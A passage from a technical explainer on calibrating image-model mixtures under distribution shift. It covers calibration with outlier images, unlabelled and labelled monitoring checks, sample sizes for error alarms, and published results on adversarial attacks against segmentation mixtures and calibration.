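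For class probabilities, the broadest evidence on real shifts comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained 420 models on eight image tasks ranging from wildlife photographs to mammograms. For their single models, including unrelated texture pictures in calibration mattered more than the choice of calibration method. With these pictures, temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shift, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The pictures helped even on medical images, which look nothing like them, probably because they give the calibrator examples of inputs on which the model should not be confident.

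If the pictures make a model underconfident on familiar images, a fixed threshold refers more of those images than the costs justify. Hekler (2025) reports that recent image networks such as ConvNeXt are already underconfident on familiar data and that their calibration error falls as the shift grows. A method that lowers confidence further might do harm, so a team should first check whether its own model is overconfident or underconfident.

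Roschewitz and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from large pre-trained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever calibration method they used. Ensembles of three models were also better calibrated than their individual members. But even with recalibration and robust training, the system still needs monitoring in use.

### Checks in operation

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
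|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | A rise in doubtful inputs; work outgrowing the reviewers | New errors with low scores |
| Distribution of scores | A drift that has not yet crossed the threshold | Errors whose scores look normal |
| Expert use (each expert's average gate weight) | A new mix of domains, such as more motorway driving | Unfamiliar scenes that the gate assigns to a familiar expert |
| Error rate per score band, on new labels | Whether the fitted probabilities still hold | Rare errors, and differences between domains within a band |

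The first three checks need no labels, so they can run continuously. Expert use is worth monitoring in a soft mixture because a change in the mix of routing configurations can leave the model poorly calibrated, but a steady gate alone is weak evidence that calibration still holds.

None of these three checks detects experts that confidently agree on a wrong answer. Referrals produce labels only for cases above the threshold, so the team also has to label a random sample of the cases below it.

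The sample can be fairly small. Suppose the team labels 200 predictions from the lowest band, each from a different image, and raises an alarm at six or more errors. If the error rate is still 1 per cent, about 2 per cent of checks will raise a false alarm. If the rate has risen to 5 per cent, the check will detect the rise 94 per cent of the time. With 100 labels and an alarm at four or more errors, it will detect the same rise only 74 per cent of the time.

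Labels can be hard to get when they matter most. *LaSCal* (2024) gives the example of a disease outbreak, when labelled patient data are both necessary and costly. The paper proposes a way to calibrate without new labels when only the class frequencies have changed. Dark asphalt falls outside those cases because it changes what a pavement looks like.

Pooling the labels can also hide a failure in one condition. If the lowest band has a 1 per cent error rate overall and a tenth of its predictions come from night driving, the error rate could be 10 per cent at night and zero by day. *Robust Calibration with Multidomain Temperature Scaling* (2022) treats moving from a pool of 76 kinds of image corruption to a single kind as a distribution shift, and measures calibration separately for each kind. A team using a mixture-of-experts model can do the same by road type, weather or dominant expert.

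### Deliberate manipulation

People can also alter inputs on purpose to make a model fail. In 2024, Pavlitska and colleagues tested road-scene mixtures against small image changes designed with full knowledge of the model. They conclude that mixtures are more robust than ensembles in most cases, but nearly all the models they compared failed under attack. The milder of two attacks on individual images lowered the mIoU of the most robust mixture from 0.443 to 0.130, and the stronger one lowered it to 0.028. The equal-weight average of the same experts fell from 0.342 to 0.074 under the milder attack and 0.013 under the stronger one. When the same alteration was applied to every image, the mixture did no better than the average (0.011 against 0.012) and worse than a single network (0.036).

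These experiments measured segmentation accuracy, so they don't show whether the experts' disagreement rises on manipulated images. Evidence from other models is mixed. Smith and Gal found in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) that mutual information seemed effective at detecting adversarial examples, but they also identified ways Monte Carlo dropout fails to detect them. Emde, Pinto and colleagues show in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) that attacks can significantly harm calibration.

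Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *CalCErt* that an attack can make a model's confidence badly wrong even when the model keeps the right label. They calculate an upper limit on the calibration error that small changes to medical images can cause. For one common network, the limit held in at least 95 per cent of confidence bins on familiar data, but in only 23 to 57 per cent on shifted data. Protection calculated on familiar data may therefore be weakest where the inputs are already unusual.

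Conformal prediction does not solve this problem, because a manipulated input is not exchangeable with the calibration data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes how the prediction sets can then miss the true label while looking certain, or become too large to be useful. In a system that refers uncertain cases to reviewers, the first failure lets errors through and the second could send reviewers more cases than they can handle. A low disagreement score is therefore not evidence that an input is genuine, and a team that expects attackers needs safeguards that don't depend on the score.
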